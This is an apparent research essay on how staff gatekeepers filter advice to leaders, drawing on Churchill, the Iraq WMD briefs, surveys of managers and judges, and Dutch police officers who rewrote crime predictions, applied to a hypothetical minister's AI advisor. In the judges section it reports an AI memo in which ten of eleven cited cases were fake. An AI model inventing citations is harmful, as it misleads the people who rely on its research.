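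Even if Churchill had read all the data himself instead of relying on the adviser, he would still have had to guess how German civilians would react. An AI advisor could have found the arithmetic errors in seconds, but it would have had no better evidence about morale.

### Short briefs on Iraqi weapons

In 2005 the WMD Commission, appointed by President George W. Bush, reported on why US intelligence had been wrong about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. It compared short articles on the subject from the President's Daily Brief, which went to Bush and a few senior officials, with a 90-page National Intelligence Estimate from October 2002, which Congress also received.

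The WMD Commission found most of the estimate's faults in the daily briefs too, in worse form. The briefs often gave no sign of how uncertain their conclusions were. Some attributed a claim to several sources when it rested heavily on one of them. Others used information from a known fabricator months after an official notice had warned about him, and some titles were more alarming than the articles beneath them. In its letter to Bush, the commission concluded that attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data had overstated the case. Similarly, in experiments by Graeber and colleagues, people passed on a prediction but dropped the information about its reliability.

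The leader's questions could make this worse. When a senior official asked a follow-up question, analysts usually answered with another brief in the same format, which other officials also saw. One person's curiosity could therefore produce a stack of briefs, and the other readers might take their number as a sign of the topic's importance.

The longer estimate did not reliably solve the problem. It was almost twice the usual length, which encouraged officials to read only the summary, where there were fewer qualifications. The length also suggested that there was plenty of evidence. The phrase "most agencies believe" could hide that the agency with the most expertise disagreed.

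The daily briefs and the estimate were both wrong about whether Iraq had such weapons, so a more careful brief would probably still have told Bush that it did. The commission saw only a limited selection of the briefs. When the *Washington Post* implied that Bush had seen better intelligence than Congress, the White House (2005) replied by quoting the commission's finding that the briefs were "more alarmist" and "less nuanced" than the estimate.

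The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission could not show whether officials had pushed the agencies too little or the White House had pushed them too much. If Bush's staff had made clear which answer they wanted, the writers of the briefs were responding to that pressure as well as creating it. US intelligence agencies have since adopted written standards that require analysts to express uncertainty, but the commission's comparison cannot show how much difference such rules would have made in 2002.

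### The debate over raw intelligence

The case of the daily briefs on Iraq supports showing leaders more of the underlying material, as Churchill demanded, because each summary can remove another qualification. Wavell's defeats support the opposite approach of letting specialists interpret the material first.

Officials also disagreed about this before the Iraq war. The magazine Arms Control Today reported that Pentagon staff reviewed intelligence themselves and briefed the staffs of the National Security Council and the vice president on suspected links between Iraq and terrorists. A former senior State Department official said their conclusions were more alarmist than those of the intelligence agencies, but was unsure how much these had influenced policymakers. Supporters of such reviews could reply that specialists also make mistakes, and specialists were badly wrong about Iraqi weapons.

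Raw material mainly shows what its author wrote. One of Churchill's files contains a Japanese naval attaché's optimistic appraisal of Germany's military position in late 1944, a few months before Germany surrendered. Even if codebreakers decrypted such a message perfectly, a reader who took it at face value would be badly misinformed. To interpret it, the reader needs to know how well informed the attaché was and what his superiors wanted to hear.

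A leader could get both the original and a specialist's comment on it. The leader would then see what the specialist had left out, and the specialist could explain why a striking sentence deserved little weight. But there were too many decrypts for Churchill to read them all, so someone had to decide which originals he saw.

A minister could read an AI advisor's raw output minutes after an analyst has asked a question, but the output, like a raw intercept, would need interpretation. She might be less likely to realise this, because the text would probably be fluent and well organised, unlike an intercepted message full of unfamiliar names. A court case that the advisor had invented would look just like a real one. Giving her the raw output together with the analyst's corrections would be safer than giving her either alone.

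### Making advisers argue in front of the leader

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed another remedy, which he called multiple advocacy. Advisers with different views argue their cases in front of the leader, while a neutral official, whom George called a custodian, manages the debate. If one adviser has a large staff and another has none, the custodian also finds help for the weaker side. If nobody supports a plausible option, the custodian brings in someone to argue for it.

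George's three conditions were that the advisers have roughly comparable information, skill and standing, that the leader take part, and that there be enough time for a real debate. Churchill's system in 1942 met few of these. Tizard had expertise and good arguments, but Cherwell had Churchill's confidence, and no neutral official made the two men argue in front of Churchill.

President Dwight Eisenhower had tried something close to George's proposal in 1953. He had three teams prepare competing strategies towards the Soviet Union and present them to him and his senior officials. Each team had to make the best case for its assigned approach, so nobody could win just by having the only worked-out plan.

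The most obvious objection is that the custodian has daily access to the leader and controls who speaks, which gives a custodian with opinions a lot of power to promote them. Kissinger held the post that a neutral manager would have held, and used it to become Nixon's main adviser on foreign policy. Advisers may also trade support for each other's favourite projects instead of having a real argument. A leader who dislikes open conflict, as Nixon did, may stop attending. Eisenhower's exercise also took weeks, and the port minister wanted a page by Friday.

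In his work on national security institutions, Tyler Jost quotes a more basic complaint from Kissinger, that a large bureaucracy, however organised, "confuses wise policy with smooth administration". Even a well-managed debate could produce a compromise that satisfies every department without solving the problem.

Two sides of a debate could also be less independent than they look if they rely on the same AI advisor. If Silva and Brandt argued for and against the port contract in front of the minister, she would hear about both the expected gain and the security service's concerns. But both would share the advisor's mistakes, so the custodian would have to make sure that at least one side used other evidence.

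### How crises ended under different institutions

Finding out whether leaders usually do better when they hear from more officials requires studying successes as well as famous failures. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Jost studied international crises since the Second World War and calculated that the states that began them fell short of their goals more than half the time. He asked whether the way information reached the leader helps explain which states failed.

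Jost classifies a country's national security institutions by how easily officials can get information to the leader, and by whether diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers share information and can challenge one another's reports.

| Type | How information moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Agencies inform the leader and check one another | India after it created a National Security Council in the late 1990s |
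| Siloed | Each agency reports to the leader but shares little with the others | Pakistan in the 1990s |
| Fragmented | The leader largely shuts the agencies out | China in its 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union |

He calls a fourth type dictatorial, but it is rare and he spends little time on it.

Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, reviews Jost's results, which cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Leaders with integrated institutions achieved their goals in crises more often than leaders with other types. The type of institution also predicted crisis outcomes better than whether the country was a democracy did. In a related article, Jost argues that when officials can reach leaders easily and agencies compete to evaluate each other's information, leaders are less likely to start crises that fail.

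His case studies suggest how the failures happened. Before India's defeat by China in 1962, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru set up military outposts on disputed land because he thought China was unlikely to retaliate. He had sidelined his defence advisers, who feared that India could not hold the outposts, in favour of civilian ones. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, heard from his officials before the 1999 Kargil conflict, but their agencies shared little with one another, so he had no good way to test the army's advice against what his diplomats knew about the likely foreign reaction.

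*The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) compares how Mao Zedong handled a feared invasion from Taiwan in 1962 and the border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969. In 1962, Mao let officials debate the crisis. By 1969, he had cut himself off from them during the Cultural Revolution, and he wrongly expected an ambush of Soviet troops to ease tensions. Mao's personality alone is a less convincing explanation for the difference because he was the leader in both crises, although his circumstances and his opponent had changed.

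Leaders may shut out well-informed officials because those officials can embarrass them, leak, or in some countries organise a coup. Jost found that leaders choose institutions partly according to how much they fear these threats. This makes his main result harder to interpret, because a leader who trusts capable officials may build an integrated system but would perhaps have done well in a crisis without it. Similarly, a leader who fears a coup may make poor decisions for reasons unrelated to how the advisory system is set up.

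Mastro raises a different difficulty with the case studies, which focus on why leaders did not hear officials who turned out to be right. Before the event, the same bureaucracy probably also contained people who were confidently wrong, and the leader could not know which were which. She adds that leaders may reject accurate information because it conflicts with what they believe. Integrated institutions do not always prevent either problem. Lyndon Johnson, like Eisenhower, had a National Security Council, but he preferred to discuss Vietnam with a few people over lunch on Tuesdays.

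The data also include only crises that leaders began. If cautious officials talked a leader out of a confrontation that would have succeeded, the missed opportunity would not appear as a failure.

Other work suggests that a leader's advisers matter as well as the rules. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, found that advisers' dispositions shape a state's foreign policy even after accounting for the leader's own. Casler and Jost (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, used India's dealings with China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965 to show how poor coordination inside a government can garble its messages to its rivals.

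None of these studies measured a single gatekeeper's influence. Still, a minister who hears from an AI advisor only through Silva is in much the same position as Sharif. She gets a report that nobody in the ministry except Silva can compare with the advisor's answer. If the result applies to her case, letting a second department read and challenge the answer should help her more than a longer report from Silva.

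### Asking an AI advisor again

If a minister who doubts a page about a port contract has access to the AI advisor, she can ask it her own question and get an answer within minutes, whereas Churchill had no way to ask Paulus whether the troops at Tobruk were really exhausted.

Leaders could already question some human sources. John F. Kennedy often sent questions back to the CIA after reading his daily brief, according to CNN (2016), and he asked for more information about one item just before his trip to Texas in November 1963. But officials had to find the answer and write it up, and the agency knew that the president had asked. With an AI advisor, follow-up questions take much less work to answer, and a leader can ask them without embarrassing their staff.

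A leader who can query an AI advisor directly may still choose not to. In 1970 Marshall suggested giving Kissinger a screen on which he could choose subjects, read each in as much detail as he wanted and press a button to request more. The system would have recorded what he read, so that the agencies could learn what he found useful. Marshall thought it might later suit Nixon too, but warned that top executives generally disliked gadgets and called it "very chancy" to try one on the president directly. Nixon's main obstacle was not technical, since he could have read his intelligence briefings by opening the envelopes they came in.

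Asking again also matters more with an AI advisor, because its answers depend on the question. A decrypted telegram contained the same words whether Morton or Churchill read it. If the minister demands Brandt's raw output, she gets eleven pages about what could go wrong under the contract, because that is what Brandt asked about. Churchill's remedy would protect her against filtering of the answer, but she would have to ask her own question to avoid Brandt's framing. The historical cases are therefore better evidence about how staff select and present answers than about how they choose questions.

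The questions someone asks an AI advisor could also mislead her, and not only because they might reveal the answer she hopes for. If she asks ten follow-up questions about security, she may get so much text about it that it seems more important than a trade forecast. The WMD Commission saw the same thing happen with daily briefs, but an AI advisor can produce in an afternoon as much text as analysts wrote in weeks.

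Human sources were also protected because they could act on their own behalf, which an AI advisor normally can't do. Helms ignored an instruction he didn't believe and stayed in the meeting. Tizard wrote to a minister when he saw Cherwell's figures. Marshall expected the CIA to fight any attempt to stop its daily brief, because the agency had so much invested in it. If Silva misquoted the AI advisor, somebody else in the ministry would have to notice.

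## Surveys of managers who get computer output through staff

Like presidents and prime ministers, ordinary managers in the 1970s and 1980s depended on staff for information, much of it from computers. Researchers called this "chauffeured" use because someone else operated the computer for the manager. Many researchers expected managers to do better once they could use a computer themselves.

### Printouts for mayors and terminals for presidents

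*Management Utilization of Computers in American Local Governments* (Dutton and Kraemer, 1978) reports a 1975 survey of the chief executives of larger US cities and counties. Of the 509 who answered the relevant questions, 44% often received computer-generated reports from their departments, and 56% had staff who often used computer output to prepare reports. Most of these governments processed computer jobs in batches, so a mayor could not type a question and get an immediate answer. Someone had to order a listing, such as sick leave by department, and producing it often meant combining several files.

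Dutton and Kraemer counted the staff's use of computers as indirect use by the executive. This is a sensible way to measure how far computers had spread, but it does not distinguish between an assistant passing on a whole printout and passing on one figure from it. They also found that executives benefited more from computers where top management controlled computing decisions and departments had less say in designing the systems. A decision-maker may therefore influence what reaches her without using the computer herself.

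By 1980 some company heads wanted to rely less on their staff. Rockart and Treacy (1980), in *Executive Information Support Systems*, studied 20 companies that were building systems for top managers. They wrote that senior executives in most large companies got late, heavily summarised reports in fixed formats, and that staff did any further analysis, if it was done at all. Ben Heineman, head of the conglomerate Northwest Industries, wanted his own system because he believed in "not being the captive of any particular source of information". In January 1977 he and five colleagues got access to more than 70 standard reports. By February he was demanding analyses that the system could not do.

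Executives who used a terminal themselves sometimes still depended on other people's choices. The president of one large bank could call up reports with a few keystrokes, but his database held only the data needed for reports that the computer department had already designed. At the forestry company Weyerhaeuser, the controller's staff could choose from 200 standard reports, and a programmer wrote any new kind of report within 24 hours. Specialists at both companies could no longer withhold a standard report, but users still needed them for any question that the existing reports did not cover. Rockart and Treacy chose companies that had invested heavily in such systems, so their cases show what direct use could achieve rather than what it usually achieved.

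Alter, in *Why is Man-Computer Interaction Important for Decision Support Systems?*, was less impressed. He studied interactive systems in business, expecting managers and machines to achieve more together. Many of the systems provided computing power on demand, but users could rarely say what difference the interaction had made to the result.

### The survey of city department heads

Kraemer, Danziger, Dunkle and King (1993) tested the expectation on a larger scale in *The Usefulness of Computer-Based Information to Public Managers*. In 1988 they surveyed 260 department heads in 46 US cities. They measured how much each manager used a computer personally, used one through staff, and relied on computer experts. The managers also rated how useful computer-based information was to them for two kinds of task.

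Indirect use correlated at 0.14 with usefulness for both kinds of task. Direct use was not significantly linked to usefulness for either kind. Kraemer and colleagues' regressions, which combined several possible influences, explained only 10% to 14% of the variation in the ratings.

A correlation of 0.14 is small and accounts for about 2% of the variation in ratings. If both measures follow bell curves, about 54 in 100 managers with above-average indirect use would give above-average ratings, compared with 50 if there were no link.

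The correlation of 0.14 is also only just distinguishable from chance. With 260 managers, a correlation has to reach about 0.12 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.26. Direct use could have had a correlation of 0.10 and still counted as showing no link. The survey therefore doesn't establish that getting information through staff is better than getting it directly. It is better evidence against the common expectation, because a large benefit from direct use would probably have shown up.

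Kraemer and colleagues attributed the result to staff who know both the computer systems and the manager's work. These staff can find and interpret the relevant information, so the manager doesn't have to learn how. The researchers advised organisations to appoint information brokers, who would get computer-based information for managers and put it into a usable form. An information broker is a formally appointed gatekeeper, so they were in effect recommending the arrangement that gave Silva and Brandt their power.

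Managers can find a report useful even when it is inaccurate. The port minister would probably have rated either analyst's page highly, since each was short, clear and ready by Friday. She might have rated the advisor's report lower, since it was eleven pages long and gave an uncomfortable range of outcomes. She could not have complained about the missing break clause, because she didn't know the advisor had suggested one. A broker who slants every report the way the manager likes might even get higher ratings. The same problem affects other evidence from satisfied managers, including those at the Dutch police who were happy with the officers interpreting an algorithm for them.

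Cause and effect could also be reversed, since managers who already find computer-based information useful have a reason to ask their staff for more of it. A well-run city may also have both better data and better analysts. A researcher could test whether brokers improve decisions by assigning them at random to some departments and later comparing, for example, the accuracy of each department's budget forecasts.

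Even so, the survey helps explain why gatekeepers last. Managers who are content with what staff bring them have little reason to look for a second route, so nobody has to forbid them one. Applying this to an AI advisor requires some caution, because the city computers mostly held records such as budgets and personnel lists. Two assistants who asked for the same budget balance would have got the same number. An AI advisor also makes recommendations, which can change with the wording of the question, so a gatekeeper today has more room to influence the result than a city's information broker had.

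### Librarians as search intermediaries

A similar debate took place over commercial databases of articles and company information. Culnan (1983), in *Chauffeured Versus End User Access to Commercial Databases*, studied 184 professionals who searched such databases themselves or through an intermediary. Intermediaries appeared to suit people with a one-time need for new information, while direct searching suited people who used the same database regularly. This is likely because only regular users searched enough to justify the time spent learning a database's commands. By this standard, it made sense to query the AI advisor about the port contract through an intermediary, but a minister who approved contracts every week should have learned to query it directly.

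The intermediary was often a librarian. Suppliers typically charged by the minute, so librarians planned their search terms before connecting. *How good are clinical MEDLINE searches?* (McKibbon et al., 1990) compared librarians with other searchers. It used 104 questions that hospital doctors and trainees had searched Medline, a database of medical articles, to answer after a few hours of training. For each question, an experienced clinician and a librarian then ran their own searches. The librarians found more of the relevant articles than these novices did, and fewer irrelevant ones. The experienced clinicians found as many relevant articles as the librarians, but more irrelevant ones.

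Only about a fifth of the relevant articles turned up in more than one of the three searches. A doctor who received just one search would have missed many articles that another competent searcher would have found, although nobody had concealed anything. Silva and Brandt differed in much the same way. The result suggests that a second searcher can be worth having even when the first is skilled and honest.

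Search became much cheaper and simpler during the 1990s. Libraries bought databases on disc, which ended per-minute charges, and web search engines accepted ordinary words and put the most likely results first. Medline became free to search on the web in 1997. Once a failed search cost nothing, people without a librarian's skill could try several poor searches instead of asking a librarian for one good one. Culnan (1983), in *The Dimensions of Accessibility to Online Information Systems*, noted that earlier research had found a strong link between how accessible a source seemed and how much people used it. Librarians kept the work where missing an article matters most, such as exhaustive searches for medical reviews.

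Decision-makers did not necessarily search for themselves once librarians stopped doing it for them. Nicholas (1995) studied research assistants who used POLIS, the British Parliament's database. A librarian would call such an assistant an end user, but the assistant is an intermediary for a member of Parliament who reads only the assistant's note. The assistant probably also had less training in searching than the librarian.

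### Who uses AI directly, by rank

If chatbots follow the pattern of web search, many leaders should now be using them, and in the United States many are. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* tracks the share of employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week. The first two rows below cover US employees in general, and the third covers only organisations that provide AI tools to staff.

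| Use AI at least a few times a week | Leaders | Managers | Employees who manage nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17% | 15% | 9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 51% | 36% | 26% |
| February 2026, where employers offer AI tools | 67% | 52% | 46% |

Leaders are about twice as likely as employees in the lowest rank to use AI frequently, but only about one and a half times as likely where employers offer the tools, so part of the gap seems to come from access. Gallup also points out that senior people more often have desk jobs, with a lot of writing and planning that AI can help with. Gallup defines a leader as anybody who manages other managers, so the group can include regional sales directors as well as chief executives.

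Top executives probably do not use AI more than the people who work for them, even though senior managers more broadly are frequent users. Yotzov and colleagues found that about 69% of executives used AI for an hour a week or less, or not at all, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. Executives in the United States averaged 1.7 hours a week, against about 1.8 for employees, and those in Britain averaged 1.4, against about two. Chief executives used AI more often than finance directors, who made up most of the British respondents. These averages measure time, while the figures for senior managers measure frequency, and somebody who asks a chatbot one quick question every day is a frequent user but may spend only minutes on it.

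The share of British executives who used no AI in a typical week fell from 45% in early 2025 to 25% the following winter. At that pace, any estimate of how many leaders depend entirely on staff may be out of date within a year.

None of these figures measures how often executives get AI output through staff. A chief executive who uses a chatbot to polish emails every morning may still get an AI advisor's output on a takeover only through analysts who query it on a closed network. In 1975, Dutton and Kraemer asked chief executives how often their staff used computer-generated information to prepare reports. Asking the same question about AI today would be more informative than asking again about personal use.

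### Judges and their clerks

The closest recent equivalent is a survey of American federal judges, whose law clerks research cases and draft documents for them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) asked judges how they and others in their offices used AI. They sent the survey to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025, and 112 replied.

Legal research was the most common use of AI both for judges and for others in their offices. About 30% of judges used AI for it themselves, and about 40% said that others in their offices did. The difference is about ten judges, so these results are not evidence that most judges leave AI to their clerks. Judges who used AI tended to have staff who used it too. Judges reported more use by themselves than by others for only two tasks, preparing questions for a hearing and making decisions, and only about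 2% used AI to make decisions.

The judges' comments show more of the gatekeeping than the percentages do. One wrote that law clerks were the main users of AI. Another used no AI tools but had a spouse who used them and shared the research findings. Several did not know whether or how their staff used AI. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report their staff's use than to exaggerate it, so the 40% may be too low. About a quarter of judges had no official AI policy for their staff.

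A judge who doesn't know that a clerk used AI cannot ask for the raw output. In one office, a clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI's memo were fake. She told the judge, who still did not know which system she had used. Other judges learn about AI use only after it causes trouble. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Judge Julien Neals blamed an intern's use of generative AI for a flawed opinion and then banned the technology in his office. A ban stops staff from consulting AI only if they obey it, and it gives those who don't a reason to hide their use.

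These results come from the fewer than one in four judges who chose to answer. A judge also reads the parties' own arguments, so a clerk has less control over what a judge hears than an analyst with exclusive access to the AI advisor has over what a minister hears.

### What executives do with AI output

Company leaders receive AI-generated work from staff as well. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group. The group concluded that leaders have to review growing volumes of such work, and 37% of respondents said ownership of leadership decisions about AI was unclear or inconsistent. Staff who pass on AI output to a leader with too much to review have the same advantage that Aghion and Tirole attributed to subordinates of an overloaded superior.

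Leaders may also be inclined to believe what they receive. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of other employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reported the same two-to-one gap a month earlier, probably from the same survey. If leaders also trust AI answers that someone else obtained, a gatekeeper could make her own opinion more persuasive by presenting it as the AI's. But the respondents were all AI users, who may trust AI more than other people do, and trusting an answer they read themselves is different from trusting a colleague's summary of one.

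Managers who query AI themselves seem to value control over the question. Kohl (2026), in *How Managers Make Sense of AI Versus Human Advice*, interviewed 11 managers, who mostly used AI to structure their thinking, generate options and speed up early analysis. They felt in control partly because they wrote careful prompts and supplied the context, and partly because they could check and reject the answer. A manager who leaves the querying to staff can still reject the answer, but gives up control over the prompt and context and much of the ability to check the answer.

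The managers in Kohl's study also turned AI output into their own reasons when they had to justify a decision to others. They are gatekeepers to the board above them. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common this is, but if managers used AI more directly, the gatekeeping could move up a level instead of ending.

### Whether plain language makes the chauffeur unnecessary

In *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval*, Jarke, Turner and colleagues (1983) observed that many interfaces already let people question databases in everyday language, but that few researchers had tested how useful they were. Today's AI advisors have largely removed the obstacle those interfaces addressed, because a minister can question them without learning a command language. A question to an ordinary chatbot also costs almost nothing. Many government agencies now give chatbots to large parts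 of their workforce, so lack of an account is becoming a weaker reason to go through staff.

This undermines Culnan's case for using an intermediary for a one-time need, at least where the difficulty was learning the system. But users still have to know what to ask. A database with a command language rejected a badly formed query, but an AI advisor will usually give a fluent answer even to a question that leaves out the most important fact. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people who could type whatever they liked still did worse than the models did when given the full scenario.

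Kraemer and colleagues' argument for information brokers also still holds in part, because it rested on knowledge of the manager's work as well as skill with computers. A good analyst knows that the finance minister has threatened to resign over the port and that last year's trade forecast was wrong. An AI advisor could use both facts if somebody supplied them, and the analyst's own minister may know more about the threat than the analyst does. Checking an answer takes longer than asking the question, and when answers are easier to get, there are more of them to check. A busy minister will therefore still want staff, but she no longer needs to put every question through them.

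Being able to query an AI in plain language changes very little when the files are secret. The port minister could ask a chatbot on her own phone, but she could not attach the bids or the security service's note, so she would get only general advice about port contracts. For advice about this contract, she would still need access to the closed network or help from one of the three analysts who have it.

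## Fieldwork on staff who interpret algorithms for managers

The city department heads in Kraemer and colleagues' survey could say how useful they found the computer output they received through staff, but not what the staff had left out. A researcher who sits beside the staff for long enough can see both. The closest study of this kind took place at a police station in a large Dutch city, where intelligence officers read an algorithm's crime predictions and advised police managers on where to send patrols. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) gives the fullest account. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, which Waardenburg wrote with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva, reports the same study.

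From October 2016 to April 2019, Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing the station's intelligence department, which had about 15 staff. She went with them to management meetings and briefings, and held 33 interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, managers and patrol officers. She also did some of the intelligence officers' work herself and later taught newcomers to use the system. This gave her an unusually close view of the work, but may also have made her somewhat sympathetic to the intelligence officers' side. The system had arrived in 2015, so her account of its first months probably relies partly on people's memories.

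The police managers never really looked at the predictions themselves. One told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." The managers seem to have had permission to look but no interest, so by habit only the officers did.

### How the system predicted crime

The police's own data scientists built the Crime Anticipation System. They divided the Netherlands into squares of 125 by 125 metres and compiled three years of fortnightly records for each square. Each record contained 47 predictive variables, such as the average house price and the time since the last burglary, and showed whether a particular crime had happened there within the fortnight.

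The system learned from these records by logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each variable a weight. It multiplies each variable by its weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For example, if a recent burglary adds 0.7 to a square's score, the odds of another roughly double, so a 1% chance becomes about 2%. Every week the software produced new maps for four types of crime, in four-hour time slots. Squares above a certain probability were coloured, with darker colours for higher probabilities.

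Rienks and Schuilenburg (2020) call this predictive mapping. They distinguish it from predicting who will commit a crime or become a victim, which the police in Chicago have done. The Dutch developers left out data about individuals to prevent profiling.

### Messengers, interpreters and curators

Before the system arrived, the intelligence officers looked up suspects and crime numbers for colleagues, a low-status job. Evaluators who watched a trial of the system suggested that these officers could make the predictions useful to local managers by updating them, adding information and explaining their causes. The data scientists agreed but did not think the officers needed to understand the model, and one said "they just get the maps".

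Waardenburg describes three roles that the officers took on in turn. They began as messengers, passing on every prediction. To compile the weekly list, an officer selected each of the week's 42 time slots for each of the four crimes, 168 selections in all, and typed every prediction into a document. The average list contained 28 time slots and 56 locations. The officers were afraid of leaving out a prediction that might come true, and one assumed that the managers knew what the predictions were based on anyway. The managers found the lists too long, and one admitted that they were "quick to ignore" such broad predictions.

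The officers then became interpreters who selected predictions and tried to explain them. They first wanted to know why the system had flagged a place, because the reason affects what the police should do. One officer explained that patrols make sense where there have been many burglaries, but that if the system had flagged an area because it was wealthy, it would be better to warn residents and get them to improve their locks. The officers asked for a tool that would show the reasons, and one said that even a "top three" would help. The data scientists sent a list of all the variables, but it did not show which ones mattered for a given prediction.

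The officers searched the police files for explanations and found what looked like a mistake. The system often predicted that burglaries would happen in the morning. Someone who leaves home at 8:00 and finds a broken window at 18:00 can report only that the burglary happened between those times. The officers concluded that the system counted every such burglary as happening at 8:00. Spreading it evenly over the ten hours would put only 40% of it between 8:00 and 12:00. When the officers proposed another method, the data scientists replied that their own was the "only scientifically proven method".

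The officers had more success with the managers, who told them to "give us as little as possible". They cut the list to five time slots and two locations, so the managers now saw about one in six of the time slots and one in 28 of the locations. Some of their reasons for cutting were doubtful. They deleted burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before, which removed the predictions that a manager could not have guessed from last week's reports. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, describes two officers who chose new places over ones the system often flagged, because they thought the patrols would otherwise get bored.

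The intelligence officers also added explanations that the model had not given, such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former convicts. With the managers' encouragement, they added possible suspects too. At one briefing, patrol officers objected that the man on the slide was a much "tougher guy" than the predicted nuisance suggested. The commander overruled them because the name had come from the intelligence department. The developers had kept individuals out of the data to prevent profiling, but the intelligence officers added them to the predictions afterwards, which an audit of the model alone would not have revealed.

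Finally, the officers became curators, who decided what to recommend by their own judgment. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool for storing, labelling and searching past police reports. It made no predictions, but the officers could see how it arrived at a pattern, and it took account of the whole period in which a burglary might have happened. One officer said they would spot a problem first and then check it against the prediction system, which "supports our judgment". An advisor has little influence on what people recommend if they consult it only after they have made up their minds.

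The managers did not know about this change. "We should keep these choices away from police management," the head of the intelligence department told his staff, because he thought managers just needed a clear recommendation. The officers' presentation shrank to one slide that named no source. One slide advised testing road users for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights. The officers said the managers usually followed their advice. In one email, the managers still attributed a decision about where to send a specialised team to "the home and car burglary predictions".

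The officers knowingly substituted their own judgment for the system's, but they sincerely believed their analysis was better. The managers had also made clear that they did not want to hear about methods.

### Why the officers gained influence

Waardenburg mainly blames the model's opacity. The officers could learn about police work by talking to the police, but they could not find out how the system reached a prediction, so they eventually stopped trying to translate its predictions.

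This explanation is only partly convincing, because logistic regression is one of the easier methods to inspect. The score is a sum, so the software could in principle have listed the three variables that added most to each square's score, which is what the officer had asked for. Such a list would have helped to distinguish places with many past burglaries from places that were merely wealthy, though it would not have proved what caused the burglaries. The obstacle seems to have been at least as much organisational as mathematical. The data scientists worked in another building, met the officers about twice a year, and believed the calculations probably went beyond human reasoning.

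The managers checked their phones during the officers' presentations and did not compare the advice with the maps. Because they barely informed themselves, the officers had most of the real authority over where patrols went. When the managers asked for shorter reports, they also gave the officers more to leave out.

Apparent success then strengthened the officers' position. The station won a national award after burglaries fell by 47% in a year, and the managers gave the system much of the credit. They invited the officers to regular management meetings and gave them about 20 minutes at the start to present their advice. But Waardenburg notes that burglars may have moved to cybercrime. Chance could also have contributed to the fall, since a station that wins a prize for the largest fall probably had an unusually bad year before it. Even if police work caused the fall, the officers were already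 rewriting and deleting predictions in that period, so nobody can say how much the system contributed.

The system's reputation also protected the intelligence officers' choices from criticism. Waardenburg and colleagues found that patrol officers came to trust recommendations based on data more than the views of neighbourhood officers, whom one of them called "subjective". Another had heard how many variables the system used and concluded that "that machine must really be a monster". The link to an algorithm made a colleague's judgment harder to question here, whereas Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowers trust. The commander might have listened to the objections about the suspect if he had known that an intelligence officer had found the name in a database and added it by hand.

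The officers also stood to lose influence if they went back to passing on lists. They used to wait for managers to give them tasks, but now, as one put it, they had "a seat at the table".

### Whether substitution made decisions worse

Waardenburg did not measure whether the police made better or worse decisions once the officers replaced the predictions. The officers had some good reasons to distrust the system. They were probably right about the burglary times. They also complained that it predicted thefts from cars in places where cars were not allowed, although a data scientist insisted that one of these places was a parking area. And they could use information that the model lacked, such as the recent arrest of a burglar. But choosing places to keep patrols interested has nothing to do with where crime will happen, and people easily see patterns in a few police reports.

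The software produced complete predictions every week, so the police could have kept them alongside the officers' recommendations and checked both against the crimes that followed. The comparison would have been imperfect, because a patrol may prevent the crime that would have proved the prediction right.

It isn't clear that the police ever defined success precisely enough for such a test. According to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the police decided after an evaluation to phase it out from 1 December 2025. A newspaper then reported that they had dropped it quietly, and a member of parliament asked the justice minister, Van Weel (2026), whether it had lacked clear goals and measurable criteria for success. If it had, the managers had no standard for noticing that the advice no longer came from the system.

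The fieldwork covers one station, and others may have used the predictions differently. Some evidence suggests that the change was not purely local. Waardenburg also attended regional and national meetings of intelligence officers, and near the end of her fieldwork the officers there collectively stressed the need to substitute predictions. But people who attend such meetings may be more confident than their colleagues, and they may have got the idea from one another.

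### When staff cannot change the decision

The intelligence officers could drop any prediction they disliked. *Let Me Explain* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) studied three workplaces where staff could not easily overrule an AI's decisions but still had to explain them to others. The AI provided a list of reasons, a graph or a set of scores with its decisions, but the staff often could not make sense of them.

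At a large German bank, an AI decided whether customers got a loan. Many loan consultants hid its reasons for a rejection, for instance by not turning the screen towards the customer, and gave their own instead. They feared that customers would otherwise see no need for a consultant. One found it "quite convenient" to say that inflation had led to a new income threshold, and asked, "How should the customer know?" In another conversation, a consultant insisted that a customer must have a bad entry in his credit history, though the customer knew of no outstanding debts. The consultants passed on the AI's decision unchanged, but a customer who hears an invented reason cannot fix the real problem.

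At a seed company, a machine with X-ray and light sensors took over separating good seeds from bad ones. The seed sorters at first explained its choices by colour or size, "even if that was not the reason from the model", as one admitted. The supply chain managers complained, because they needed to know exactly what was wrong with a batch to decide which country to send it to. The sorters then studied the machine's images and ran small research projects to see which features predicted how the seeds would grow. They also began meeting the managers every week to go through the images.

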